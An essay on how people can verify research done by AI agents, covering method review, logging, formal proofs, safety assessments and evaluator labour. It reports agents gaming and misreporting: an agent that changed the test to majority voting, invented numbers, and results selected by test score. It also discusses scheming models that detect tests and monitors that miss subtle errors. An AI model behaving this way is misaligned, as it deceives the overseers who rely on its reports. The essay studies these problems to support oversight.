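| Fault | What the two systems did | Reviewer's accuracy, paper alone | Reviewer's accuracy, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing convenient benchmarks | Sakana's system favoured easy ones when it could see earlier scores; Agent Laboratory usually took the first four listed | 57.5% | 72.5% |
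| Training on test data | Neither did this | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Reporting a flattering metric | No sign of intent, but Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in the instructions | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results by test score | Both did this | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Adding logs and code raised overall accuracy from 51 percent, about as good as guessing, to 74 percent. Part of this improvement comes from the study's design. The systems rarely or never trained on test data or misused metrics, so the researchers planted these faults by hand. They planted the training on test data by changing the code and logs, which left little for a reader of the paper to find. Accuracy rose by 35 and 25 points on the two planted faults, and by 15 to 17 points on the other two. The smaller gains are probably a better guide to what logs and code add in practice.

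The reviewer was a 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these figures don't show how well people or newer models would do. Even with the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound projects. If the errors were independent, a journal that ran all four checks would wrongly flag about 77 percent of sound papers at least once. An editor could have used the model to help decide where to look, but not to decide which papers to reject.

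### When the program and the claim differ

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, compared what Sakana's first system wrote with what its programs did. They asked it to find ways to make a film recommendation program use less energy. Coding errors stopped 5 of its 12 experiments. The other 7 led to papers, and 4 of those papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

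One experiment tried to save energy by using fewer parts in cross-validation, in which researchers split their data into parts and test a model on each part in turn. The plan was to try two, three, four and five parts, but the program used two every time. It also never reran the standard procedure for comparison, and the new procedure appeared more accurate. Beel and colleagues call this outcome impossible, because by design the new procedure can only save energy. A knowledgeable reader might have doubted the result from the paper alone, but would have needed the code to find out what had gone wrong.

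The system's automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers. It raised some fair points, such as the use of a single small dataset, but missed the most serious errors.

Beel and colleagues studied one topic using a language model from May 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current agents. But mismatches between claim and program still occur. Lange and colleagues reported one in October 2026, from their work on Sakana's newest system. Its agents had to improve a program that trains a small language model to solve mathematics problems. In two of three runs with Kimi K3, the agent also changed how the system tested the trained model. One such change had the model answer each question several times and submit the most common answer, instead of answering once.

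Voting of this kind raises a score without improving the training. If a model has a 60 percent chance of getting each question right, a majority of five independent answers will be right about 68 percent of the time. Voting is a legitimate way to get more correct answers, but the task was to improve the training, and the higher score made the training look better than it was.

Neither the system's scoring program nor its criteria for a valid result caught the change, because nobody had written down that the test must stay the same. People discovered it when they audited the programs by hand, and they found similar changes in a separate experiment. Some of Kimi K3's scores were invalid, but after the affected programs were removed, it still reached high scores faster and more consistently than the other models.

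A score also can't show whether a method is new. In the same case study, programs written by agents running Claude Opus 4.7 raised accuracy on a hidden test from 47.8 percent to as much as 68 percent. Lange and colleagues read the programs and found that the agents had mostly combined published techniques. The score supports the claim that these programs train a better model, but not that the agents invented a new training method.

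### How to review a method

A reviewer begins by writing the claim in one sentence, including the supposed cause of the result. "The program labels 76 percent of the solutions correctly" and "the student learned from its weak teacher" need very different evidence. Drafts often claim too much. The draft of the artificial-life paper that Sakana's newest system helped write stated that a new training method did significantly better than the standard one. The human authors added the missing statistics and changed the claim to say that the two methods performed about equally well.

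The reviewer then lists everything the method could have used, including data files, other models, web pages and the scores it received along the way. Luo and colleagues' checklist for their AI reviewer covers whether test data played any part in training or tuning, and whether the system used it only once, at the end. Sometimes the claim itself rules out a source of information. The artificial-life paper was about training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method, which works out how each connection contributed to an error. A program with hidden backpropagation might have scored higher, but it would not have answered the research question. The researchers therefore counted a strong score as progress only if the program did not use backpropagation.

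Next, the reviewer compares the text with the code. They trace each important number to the run that produced it, and check that the settings match the description and that the old and new methods were evaluated on the same test. This step would have caught both the cross-validation error and the voting. Automated code monitors can do some of this work, but they too depend on someone specifying beforehand what must stay fixed.

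The reviewer also needs to know how many attempts were made to get the reported result. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of good practice. An agent ran 38 experiments to improve a neural network that works out electric currents from magnetic images. It first measured how much the score varied between random seeds, then accepted a change only if the gain clearly exceeded that variation, and confirmed each winning change with three seeds. A reader who knows this can judge how much of the improvement might be luck.

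The last step is to remove the component that supposedly caused the gain and run the method again. In the mathematics example, a reviewer could replace the teacher's labels with random ones. The program would label the solutions just as before, which would refute the claim that it had learned from the teacher.

Such a test can also support a claim. One of Lange and colleagues' agents worked on a method that turns each part of a long document into a small add-on for a language model. The model then had to recall one of several facts from the document. Methods that combined the add-ons without regard to the question never got more than 51.7 percent of the answers right. Using the question to choose the add-on raised this to 90.8 percent, and two smaller changes brought it to 98 percent. This is good evidence that the difficulty was choosing the right add-on, at least for this artificial task.

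Removing one component at a time can mislead a reviewer when two components do the same job. If either is enough on its own, removing only one leaves the score unchanged, so both seem useless. The reviewer then has to remove them together.

### Freezing, logging and blinding

These steps are possible only if the researchers kept the right records. In the August study, Chen and colleagues locked a short paper for each method before training. Each paper gave the motivation, at least five references, the training objective, how the agent built its data, and the settings, but no results. The system later published each paper unchanged alongside the method's score.

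Freezing a paper preserves the account of one attempt, but it doesn't prevent selective reporting. A team with 150 frozen papers could still present the winner as if it had been the only idea. A reader needs the other 149, or at least a reliable count of them.

Complete logs show how many programs the agent tried. Beel and colleagues recommend logging the instructions, every code change, and the runs the system abandoned. Few developers publish this much. Of 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 percent came with code but only 38 percent with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A reviewer who has only the code can check what the final program does but not how many others the agent tried.

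Agents work too fast for anyone to write up their decisions afterwards, so Mo argues that research software should record those decisions automatically. This takes storage and can put private data at risk. Agents might also delete the records by accident, so Wen and colleagues kept theirs outside the agents' workspaces. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a system for scientists in several fields, adds a plain-language record and an "audit agent" that helps a scientist navigate a long log and understand what the research agents did. The audit agent can be wrong, so the reviewer still has to check its important answers against the log.

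Physicists have a stricter safeguard, called blinded analysis, in which they hide the answer from themselves until they have decided how to calculate it. For example, a computer might add a secret number to the measured mass of a particle. The team decides which data to exclude and how to correct for faults in the detector before the computer reveals the number. Without this precaution, people tend to look hard for errors when a result surprises them and to stop looking when it matches their expectations.

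An agent that hill-climbs can't work blind, because it needs its score after every attempt, but whoever checks its work can. Reed and colleagues have a second agent check each important result without seeing the first agent's reasoning, so that a persuasive but mistaken argument can't influence it. They recommend using a different model for the second agent, to reduce shared blind spots. People also agree on the goal and the scoring program in advance, test that program on cases with known answers, and then lock it. Reed and colleagues believe their framework reduces the effort of correcting agents, but they have not yet measured by how much.

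The frozen papers in the August study would allow another kind of blinding. They contain no results, so a reviewer could judge whether a method really addresses the problem before learning its score. A reviewer who already knows that a method came first out of 150 may accept its explanation too readily.

### Objections to reading methods

People could still follow the April study's methods and understood them quickly, but agents produce methods much faster than people can study them. At two hours each, reading all 1,601 methods from the August study would take about 3,200 hours, while reading the ten winners would take 20. Reading only the winners is sensible because a shortcut that raises the score also tends to move its method up the ranking. If the winner turns out to be a shortcut, the reviewer goes on to the runner-up. Mo proposes a similar division, with automatic checks for everything,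 human inspection of flagged items and a random sample, and a full review for high-stakes claims.

A second objection is that a method can look sound and still fail. The method that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 used the weak teacher as intended but brought no measurable gain. Both Anthropic studies found that experts are poor at predicting what will work. A laboratory that chose methods only by reading them would make many bad choices.

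A method review has to establish whether the score supports the claim. A reviewer can often do this without being able to predict the score, even when the method seems strange. One of the April agents trained the strong model on only half of the examples, chosen mainly by how well the teacher's label for each example fitted the labels of examples that the strong model treated as similar. Wen and colleagues found this idea "alien", and few people would have guessed that it would reach a PGR of 0.75. But anyone who reads the method can see that it relies on the teacher's labels and the strong model's own knowledge, as the problem required.

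The third objection is that a useful result may need no explanation. Mo draws on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who distinguished how people arrive at an idea from how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, and chemists accepted it because of the evidence. More recently, neural networks at Google DeepMind found patterns in the mathematics of knots that suggested new theorems. Nobody could fully explain how the networks found the patterns, but this didn't matter because mathematicians then proved the theorems.

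This is a good argument against demanding to know how an agent got its idea. But the experiment still has to be examined, because in most fields it is the justification for the result. If the agent changed the test or reported only the best of many runs, the evidence is flawed, wherever the idea came from.

### When a score is enough

A score can be enough when the claim is only that a program gives good answers. The answer-counting program fails only as evidence about weak supervision, so a teacher who wanted help marking homework could still choose it by its score alone, provided that the test resembled the homework and the program always had enough solutions to compare.

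A score is also enough when a cheat or a lucky guess could hardly pass the test. Ding and colleagues mention AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that searches for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers. It accepts a procedure only if the algebra is valid, so nobody has to know how the system found it. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, conclude that researchers can use agents most efficiently where they can check the result against a criterion set in advance. But the criterion must cover everything that matters. In one of Lange and colleagues' experiments, a program for analysing tables improved its average accuracy across categories but got fewer answers right overall.

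Reed and colleagues give two cases from their laboratory that show when a good score is strong evidence that a result is sound. In their view, the network that works out electric currents is very likely sound if it scores well on data they have already validated, because such a score is hard to reach by accident. In the other case, an agent tried 101 models of how a defect in a crystal absorbs and emits light, and the obvious score was how closely each model fitted the measurements. A close fit could mean that the model describes the physics correctly, or that it is flexible enough to follow the noise. For problems like this, they recommend checking whether the errors grow under particular conditions and whether the fitting procedure recovers the right values from simulated data. Both checks also produce numbers, but choosing them requires someone who understands how the method could mislead.

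## What can people check when neither the score nor the method settles it?

The answer depends on the kind of research. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work only has to raise a number. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people can test a claim by experiment or mathematical proof. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting, they can only think and argue about it. Proofs and experiments leave people different work, so the table lists them separately:

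| Kind of research | What shows that a result is right | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a number | The metric | Build the test and protect it from cheating |
| Mathematics | A proof, which a program can check | Confirm that the program checked the intended claim, then simplify and explain the proof |
| Laboratory science | Experiments | Choose the experiments and interpret them |
| Conceptual research | Only argument, at the time people need the answer | Judge the arguments |

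### Answers that anyone can check

Some mathematical results are hard to find but easy to check. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a Harvard mathematician who also works for Anthropic, posted a formula found with Claude that refutes the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. The conjecture is about functions that turn several numbers into several others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It states that if such a function passes a certain test, it can always be reversed, so that the output reveals the input. Alpöge's function takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns these three:

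- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The function passes the test, but the inputs (0, 0, −1), (½, −3, 26) and (−½, 3, 26) all give the output (−1, 0, 0), so the input can't be identified from the output alone. A reader can confirm this with a few minutes of arithmetic. The mathematician Abhishek Saha made the same point about checking the result, according to CzechCrunch's *Další důkaz, jak AI překonává lidský mozek*.

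Mathematicians now know that the conjecture is false, but they have learned little about why. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg as saying the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing". He expects more from a proof because it contains an argument people can study.

### Proofs that a program has checked

Mathematicians can check a long proof by writing it in Lean, a language so precise that a program can check every step against fixed rules. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem as written is true, barring a bug in the program. This holds however strange the argument is and whether or not a person wrote it.

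A recent example is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. Over decades, computer scientists found only slight improvements, and they built a body of theory on the hypothesis that no method could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted that hypothesis with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. The result matters for what it reveals about the problem rather than for speed, because for a million numbers the lower exponent saves about 1 percent of the steps, and the algorithm's overhead could easily outweigh that.

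Claude found the original algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and with no further human input it developed this algorithm instead. Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two computer scientists in September 2026. They simplified and strengthened it, and used published results instead of Claude's route to connect it to 3SUM. They also added a version that answers questions one at a time as they arrive. After they finished the paper, an Anthropic model proved its main results in Lean.

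A person still has to compare the formal theorem with the claim it is meant to express. The 3SUM claim is about a computer that can handle numbers of limited length in one step. If the formal definition had allowed numbers of any length, a program could pack the whole list into one very long number and do a huge amount of work in a single step. Lean would accept a correct proof about this imaginary computer, but the theorem would be irrelevant to real ones.

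Readers also need to know which claims the formal proof covers. For 3SUM, Alman and Vassilevska Williams list Lean proofs of the main results for whole numbers, including proofs of all the earlier results these depend on. The list doesn't include the algorithms for real numbers or the refutation of three related conjectures, so readers have to rely on the written proofs for those. Readers also need to check small differences between the paper and the Lean version. For finding the shortest routes between all points in a network, the paper gives an exponent of 2.9995, while the Lean version gives 2.99942. This difference is harmless because the smaller exponent is the stronger claim, but Lean would not have confirmed the paper's result if the Lean exponent had been the larger one.

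A larger set of proofs provides a little evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, which had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts, all without Lean proofs, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. This is consistent with Lean catching errors, but three cases are very few. If half of the manuscripts had no Lean proof, three withdrawals at random would all come from that half one time in eight.

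### Why explain a proof that is already correct?

Researchers kept working on 3SUM after the answer was known. The first paper took about 18 pages to explain its central routine. Karingula and Lovett, with help from swarms of AI agents, cut this to 7. By mid-November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had presented a different algorithm, with a full explanation of about 5 pages.

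The new algorithm relies on the fact that adding two binary numbers involves no carrying if they never have a 1 in the same place. For example, 5 is 0101 and 10 is 1010, so their sum, 1111, has a 1 wherever either of them does. For pairs like this, checking whether two numbers add up to a third means checking whether two sets, the positions of their 1s, combine without overlapping into a third set. Computer scientists already had a fast method for doing that, and it is easy to restrict to the sets of interest. Most pairs of numbers do overlap, so the algorithm scrambles the numbers at random, in a way that keeps true sums true, and repeats this until any matching pair has probably appeared without an overlap.

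This simpler approach also led to a new theorem. The approach works for finding five, seven or any larger odd number of entries that add up to zero, which refutes a well-known hypothesis about those problems, at least for whole numbers and algorithms that use randomness. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed the problem for more than three numbers as open, and their own approach doesn't seem to extend to it. The theorem came from looking for a simpler reason why 3SUM can be solved faster, and knowing that the first algorithm was correct would not have been enough to get it.

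The case supports part of *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and ideally turned into textbook material. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce true statements so fast that this stops happening. The number of solved problems would then rise without the understanding it used to indicate, even if every proof were correct and no agent had cheated.

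People explained the 3SUM result within weeks, with help from AI. But 3SUM is a famous problem that attracts many experts, and most AI-generated results will get less attention. OpenAI's manuscripts fall into 372 families. If four people needed a month to understand and explain each family, the whole set would take them 31 years.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) gives two objections to the declaration. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always built on theorems they haven't fully digested, some with proofs too long for one person to absorb, and that machine-checked proofs give them more to build on. That is true for anyone who only needs the theorem, but the extension to odd numbers came from reworking the proof. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding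 is the goal, but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded people for the number of results they produce. Doğan writes that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing them.

Explaining proofs may not remain human work either. Chan and colleagues mention an AI-generated 3SUM solution, checked in Lean, that appears to use the same sets as theirs but has no human-written explanation. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved a well-known hypothesis about hard problems, proposed by Russell Impagliazzo and another computer scientist. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo said he expects AI to do most of the solving and leave the verifying and explaining to people "until next year, when AI progresses further".

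### Experiments take longer and settle less

A laboratory test can show that an idea works even if no one understands it, but each test takes time and materials. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that about 11 percent of the proteins designed with its GPT-6 models had bound to their targets. At that rate, a laboratory would have to test 26 designs for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that binds, assuming the designs succeed or fail independently. A useful drug also has to do more than bind, so further experiments would have to show whether the protein has the intended effect in the body and whether it is safe.

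People therefore have to judge more than whether a test succeeded. Carlsmith lists typical questions: whether an experiment was well conducted, how to interpret it, whether that interpretation fits the other data, and what to try next. These questions have no simple score, but scientists have answered them fairly well, because wrong interpretations tend to lead to predictions that later experiments contradict. Their record is weaker where experiments are difficult. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

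Even in physics, correction can take a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. The delay was tolerable because nobody's safety depended on the aether. A failed protein design also does little harm, since the laboratory can discard it and test another.

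### How honest research can add up to a false assurance

Bowkis and colleagues argue that in AI safety, the correction could come too late. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next generation is safe. Their argument has five steps:

1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI system is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. The plan works only if this estimate is both low and accurate.
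2. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause serious harm and see what it does. They have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, judge how much it reveals about the new system, and combine it all into one estimate.
3. People make systematic errors in these judgments. Agents that learn from human feedback will make errors too, especially ones that people don't notice.
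4. Such errors are likely to be harder to find in agents' research than in human research.
5. If the assessment is too optimistic, a company may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

So agents would have to make these judgments reliably the first time, and human approval isn't enough to teach them how. This holds even if no agent sabotages the research or misleads anyone on purpose.

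The argument that automated research is worse than human research depends on the claim that its errors will be harder to find. One reason to expect this is that training selects for work that reviewers approve. Suppose some research contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones. They find 50 errors and miss 50. Training on their feedback then teaches the agents to avoid most of the obvious errors, leaving 10 obvious and 50 subtle. The reviewers now find only 14 errors, so the research seems much better, but they still miss 46.

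Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. If the model sees the name, it can tell that it is being tested and adjust its behavior. A reviewer who knew about the file name could easily change it, but subtler clues are harder to remove. AI models can sometimes recognize who wrote a text from small features of its style, so the wording of a test might also reveal that it is a test.

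Reviewers also have less time for each result because agents produce so much research. Agents may eventually rely on concepts or arguments that people can't follow at all. If agents begin to design the metrics they optimize for, a flaw in one metric will affect all the research that uses it.

### Ten papers with one assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find evidence against scheming but share an assumption about how AI models work. Invented numbers can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose researchers initially give the next system a 50 percent chance of scheming. Each paper reports a test that a safe system passes 90 percent of the time and a scheming system 30 percent of the time, so each pass triples the odds that the system is safe. If the tests are independent, ten passes multiply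 those odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.002 percent.

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared assumption is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming system would pass the tests as often as a safe one. A scheming system then has about a tenth of a safe system's chance of passing all ten. After ten passes, the probability of scheming is about 9 percent, more than 5,000 times the first estimate. Another 90 papers with the same assumption would hardly reduce it, because their tests would also fail to tell the two kinds of system apart if the assumption were wrong. Each paper can correctly report what its test shows if the assumption holds, but it is a mistake to combine the papers as if they were independent.

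Human researchers share assumptions too, but agents with the same training may share many more. People can map the dependencies, and safety engineers in other fields have methods for this, but mapping works only for dependencies that someone has noticed. A laboratory could also base its assessment on a few key papers, but if an agent selects them, people have to trust the agent's judgment about which papers matter.

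Bowkis and colleagues describe what could go wrong but don't estimate how likely it is. They propose ways to test parts of their argument. For example, one team could prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, also using agents, tries to find them. This would show which kinds of errors escape review. They also suggest measuring how much a given review method helps non-experts with questions that normally only an expert can judge.

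### Judging the researcher as well as the research

When people can't judge a piece of research directly, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, they can look at where it came from, which he calls process-focused evaluation. A physicist might check a string theory textbook by reading it, while someone without the training could ask who wrote it and whether other experts had reviewed it. Process here includes how the developer trained the agent and whether the agent generally tries to do good work, as well as the steps of a single experiment, which a method review examines.

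People usually combine the two. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. This is good evidence only because most people would find it hard to invent such a story. If the suspect were far more intelligent than the detective, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a code review that catches honest mistakes may be enough for a programmer who isn't trying to hide anything, but not for one who is. Researchers often have good reason to think their human colleagues are honestly trying, but they have less evidence of this for AI agents.

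Researchers can gather evidence about how an agent will behave on work they can't check by testing it on work they can. Suppose people can judge physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that an agent trained on level 2 would do well on level 3. They could also examine the agent's internal workings for signs of deception. An agent that deliberately behaved well in the tests could defeat the first method and perhaps the second, so both depend on being able to detect scheming.

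Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical safety research. In some ways it is easier than biology, because researchers can examine every part of an AI model, change it and rerun the experiment at computer speed. People could then use this automated work to improve how they judge conceptual research. In one experiment, developers would keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with the system's help, using different methods of checking its work. In another, researchers would insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure which methods help people find them.

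The two positions overlap. Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence, and that a mistake in it might leave no second chance. Bowkis and colleagues drew partly on his essay for the plan they criticize, but like him they recommend experiments on questions with known answers. The two sides disagree mainly about how far such experiments can be trusted. A method of checking might work well for string theory, where a correct answer exists, and still fail for a safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure how well a method works on a safety assessment without already being able to judge the assessment. Carlsmith's experiments could still be useful for ruling out methods that fail even on questions with known answers.

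### Alien science

Agents might also produce results that work but that people can't follow, which Wen and colleagues call "alien science". How much this matters depends on the field. If Lean has checked a proof that nobody understands, people lose the insight but can still rely on the theorem. If a protein works for unknown reasons, people can rely on it in the conditions they have tested. But if nobody can follow the argument that a new AI system is safe, and nobody can safely test its conclusion, people have no good reason to rely on it.

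In April 2026, Wen and colleagues could still follow the agents' methods, which used familiar techniques such as probability theory, checks for consistent answers and signals from inside the model. The researchers tracked complexity by counting lines of code and having Claude rate each method. Complexity rose with the scores early in the run, then hardly changed as the scores kept rising. The agents usually tested which parts of a method made a difference and removed most of those that didn't. This is encouraging, but the run lasted only five days, and a short program can still rest on an idea that is hard to understand.

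Wen and colleagues suggest "legibility training", which would teach agents to produce work that people can follow, so that later methods don't become too hard to verify. They haven't tested it. The obvious approach would be to reward agents when readers say they understand. Agents could then learn to write explanations that are easy to believe but wrong, much as they can learn to avoid only the errors that reviewers notice.

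A better reward would depend on what readers can do with an explanation. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar reward for an agent that condenses a large collection of research into a few new studies. The agent would be scored on how well a second agent could predict the original papers' conclusions from those studies alone. Human readers could take the same kind of test on a single method. After reading the explanation, they would predict what happens when someone removes part of the method or applies it to new data. An explanation that only sounded convincing would not help them much. But the test works only where someone can run the experiment and compare the result with the prediction, so it would help least with the judgments that are hardest to check.

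## Who will be able to do the checking, and who answers for the result?

Beel and colleagues recognized an impossible result because they knew what cross-validation can and can't do. Researchers pick up much of this knowledge from routine work, such as running experiments, fixing broken code and finding out why a promising result was wrong. Agents now do a lot of that work, so future checkers may have fewer chances to learn it.

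### The missing junior loop

Catalini and colleagues call this problem the "missing junior loop". In their model, people gain experience according to this formula:

new experience = learning rate × study^γ × (routine work + σ × simulated practice)^(1−γ)

They also lose a fixed share of their existing experience each year. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher in subjects that depend more on theory. The number σ, also between 0 and 1, measures how realistic the simulated practice is.

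Suppose γ is 0.5, the learning rate is 1, and a trainee spends 20 hours a week on study and 20 on routine work. The trainee gains √(20 × 20), or 20, units of experience. If agents take over 15 hours of the routine work, the gain falls to √(20 × 5), or 10. Spending the 15 freed hours on more study raises it only to about 13, because in this formula theory can't fully replace practice. Spending them on simulated practice with a σ of 0.6 raises it to nearly 17.

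The resulting shortage would appear slowly. If new learning halved in a field that loses 5 percent of its experience a year, the field's total experience would be only 11 percent lower after five years, because most of the people who trained earlier would still be working in it.

Catalini and colleagues don't estimate any of these quantities. They cite one study as evidence that beginners are losing routine work. In it, Brynjolfsson and co-authors found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. The study doesn't show whether laboratories are hiring fewer junior researchers.

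*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people learned to use a new programming library. Those who had AI help understood the library less well afterwards and were worse at debugging, and they didn't save a significant amount of time. Debugging is similar to what a checker does, but learning one library is very different from five years of doctoral training.

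In mathematics, AI is also taking over problems that students used to work on. Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* (2026) reports that AI can now solve many of the problems that would once have made a doctoral dissertation. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* retells the mathematician Terence Tao's account of Stadlmann, a young mathematician who published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers. Within days, several AI companies announced stronger results. If the companies had been a little earlier, Stadlmann might have learned just as much from the problem but received far less credit. These accounts explain why mathematicians are worried, but they contain no figures on hiring or on how well recent graduates judge research.

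The formula may also exaggerate the loss, because it leaves out what trainees learn by directing agents or reading transcripts. Trainees could already practise on METR's MALT collection, which includes 2,690 transcripts that people have reviewed for cheating and other misbehaviour. They could judge the transcripts and then compare their answers with the reviewers'. The practice would be only partly realistic, because METR told the model to misbehave in many of the runs.

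### Experts who train their replacements

Catalini and colleagues expect experienced checkers to lose work too, through what they call the "codifier's curse". When an expert corrects an agent or labels a transcript, the correction or label can become training data for a system that does the same check. In their model, each hour of expert judgment adds a fixed amount to the knowledge available for automation, and that amount depends on how much of the judgment companies record.

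The monitor in the earlier example sends a reviewer about 70 transcripts, of which 49 are honest. The reviewer spends 35 hours on them and explains each false alarm. If developers use the explanations to halve the false alarms, the next batch has about 46 transcripts and takes 23 hours. A reviewer paid by the hour then loses about a third of the work because the explanations were useful. Refusing to explain wouldn't help much, because another expert could sell the same explanations. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which experts would do better as a group by withholding their explanations, but each gains by selling them.

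The curse reduces the demand for checkers and the missing junior loop reduces the supply, so together they needn't cause a shortage. The danger is that systems will learn the familiar checks and leave people with the unfamiliar ones. Wen and colleagues, who are experienced researchers, predicted none of the shortcuts their agents found. Beginners can't easily start with such cases, and the monitor would have taken over the easier ones that used to prepare people for them.

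### What expert evaluators earn

Pay gives a rough idea of how scarce good evaluators are. Esposito and Zhang use records from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI systems. The records cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, and compare their hourly pay on the platform with what they reported earning in their main job:

| Group | Extra pay per hour |
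|---|---|
| Average | About 15–25% |
| Top quarter by task difficulty and scarcity of credentials | 35–50% |
| Routine tasks | Near zero |

Among people with similar credentials and experience in the same field, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The gap remained large after Esposito and Zhang accounted for how long each task took.

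Micro1 sells this labour, so it gains if customers believe that expert evaluators are scarce. The paper contains no statement of interests. Its pay figures come from a companion manuscript, co-written by Ansari and Fitoussy, that was still in preparation in May 2026, so readers could not check the sampling or the calculations.

The average premium would be weak evidence even from a neutral source, because freelancers often have no pension, paid leave or guaranteed hours. If those are worth a quarter of a salary, a 20 percent premium is a pay cut. The pay gap between hard and easy tasks is more informative, because the people doing them work through the same platform. It supports the claim that difficult evaluation costs more, but not the claim that the supply can't grow. Paying 50 percent more an hour would be a small expense for a company that trains large AI models.

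Esposito and Zhang argue that evaluators are scarce because few people have all the skills the work requires. Besides knowing the subject, an evaluator needs judgment that can't be reduced to rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and the ability to design a test. If each of these three skills were found in one lawyer in ten, and having one didn't make the others more likely, only one lawyer in 1,000 would have all three.

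However, a team can divide the skills among its members, and the shortage may have a more practical cause. According to *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026), experts know what a correct answer looks like but lack the machine-learning, statistical and software skills to turn that knowledge into a test. If so, more money would do little until better tools let them write tests directly. Agents may become such tools, since Lange and colleagues' system already turns a plain-language brief into scoring programs. Someone still has to notice what the brief leaves out, such as the rule that the agent must not change the test.

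### Why test builders spend too little

A company that can find good evaluators may still not pay for enough of their time. Esposito and Zhang point out that whoever builds a public test pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, because everyone else can use the test too.

Suppose each round of expert work on a test costs $100,000, and the first three rounds are worth $500,000, $300,000 and $150,000 to everyone who relies on the results. All three are worth doing, since each is worth more than it costs. But a builder with an α of 0.3 would receive only $150,000, $90,000 and $45,000, and would stop after the first round.

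A test builder that also sells AI models has another reason to produce a poor test. It can emphasize subjects in which its own model does well, or remove questions that make the model look bad.

This argument is standard economics and doesn't depend on micro1's data. The size of the shortfall depends on α, which Esposito and Zhang leave for others to measure. It should be small for a private test that a laboratory builds for its own agents, because the laboratory keeps most of the benefit. But laboratories also rely on public tests. Chen and colleagues used more than two dozen published benchmarks, all of which others had paid for.

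Esposito and Zhang want governments to fund independent institutes that would recruit elite evaluators, and suggest that current pay may be too low for the value of the work. Micro1 could profit from such spending, which is a good reason to want independent pay data before anyone sets the budget.

### Who signs the paper?

However good the checkers are, some errors will get through, and someone has to answer for them. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which rules out AI tools as authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) defend this rule even for agents that do most of the research. They give the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop. The child caused the damage, but the parent is morally responsible because the parent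 had a duty to supervise.

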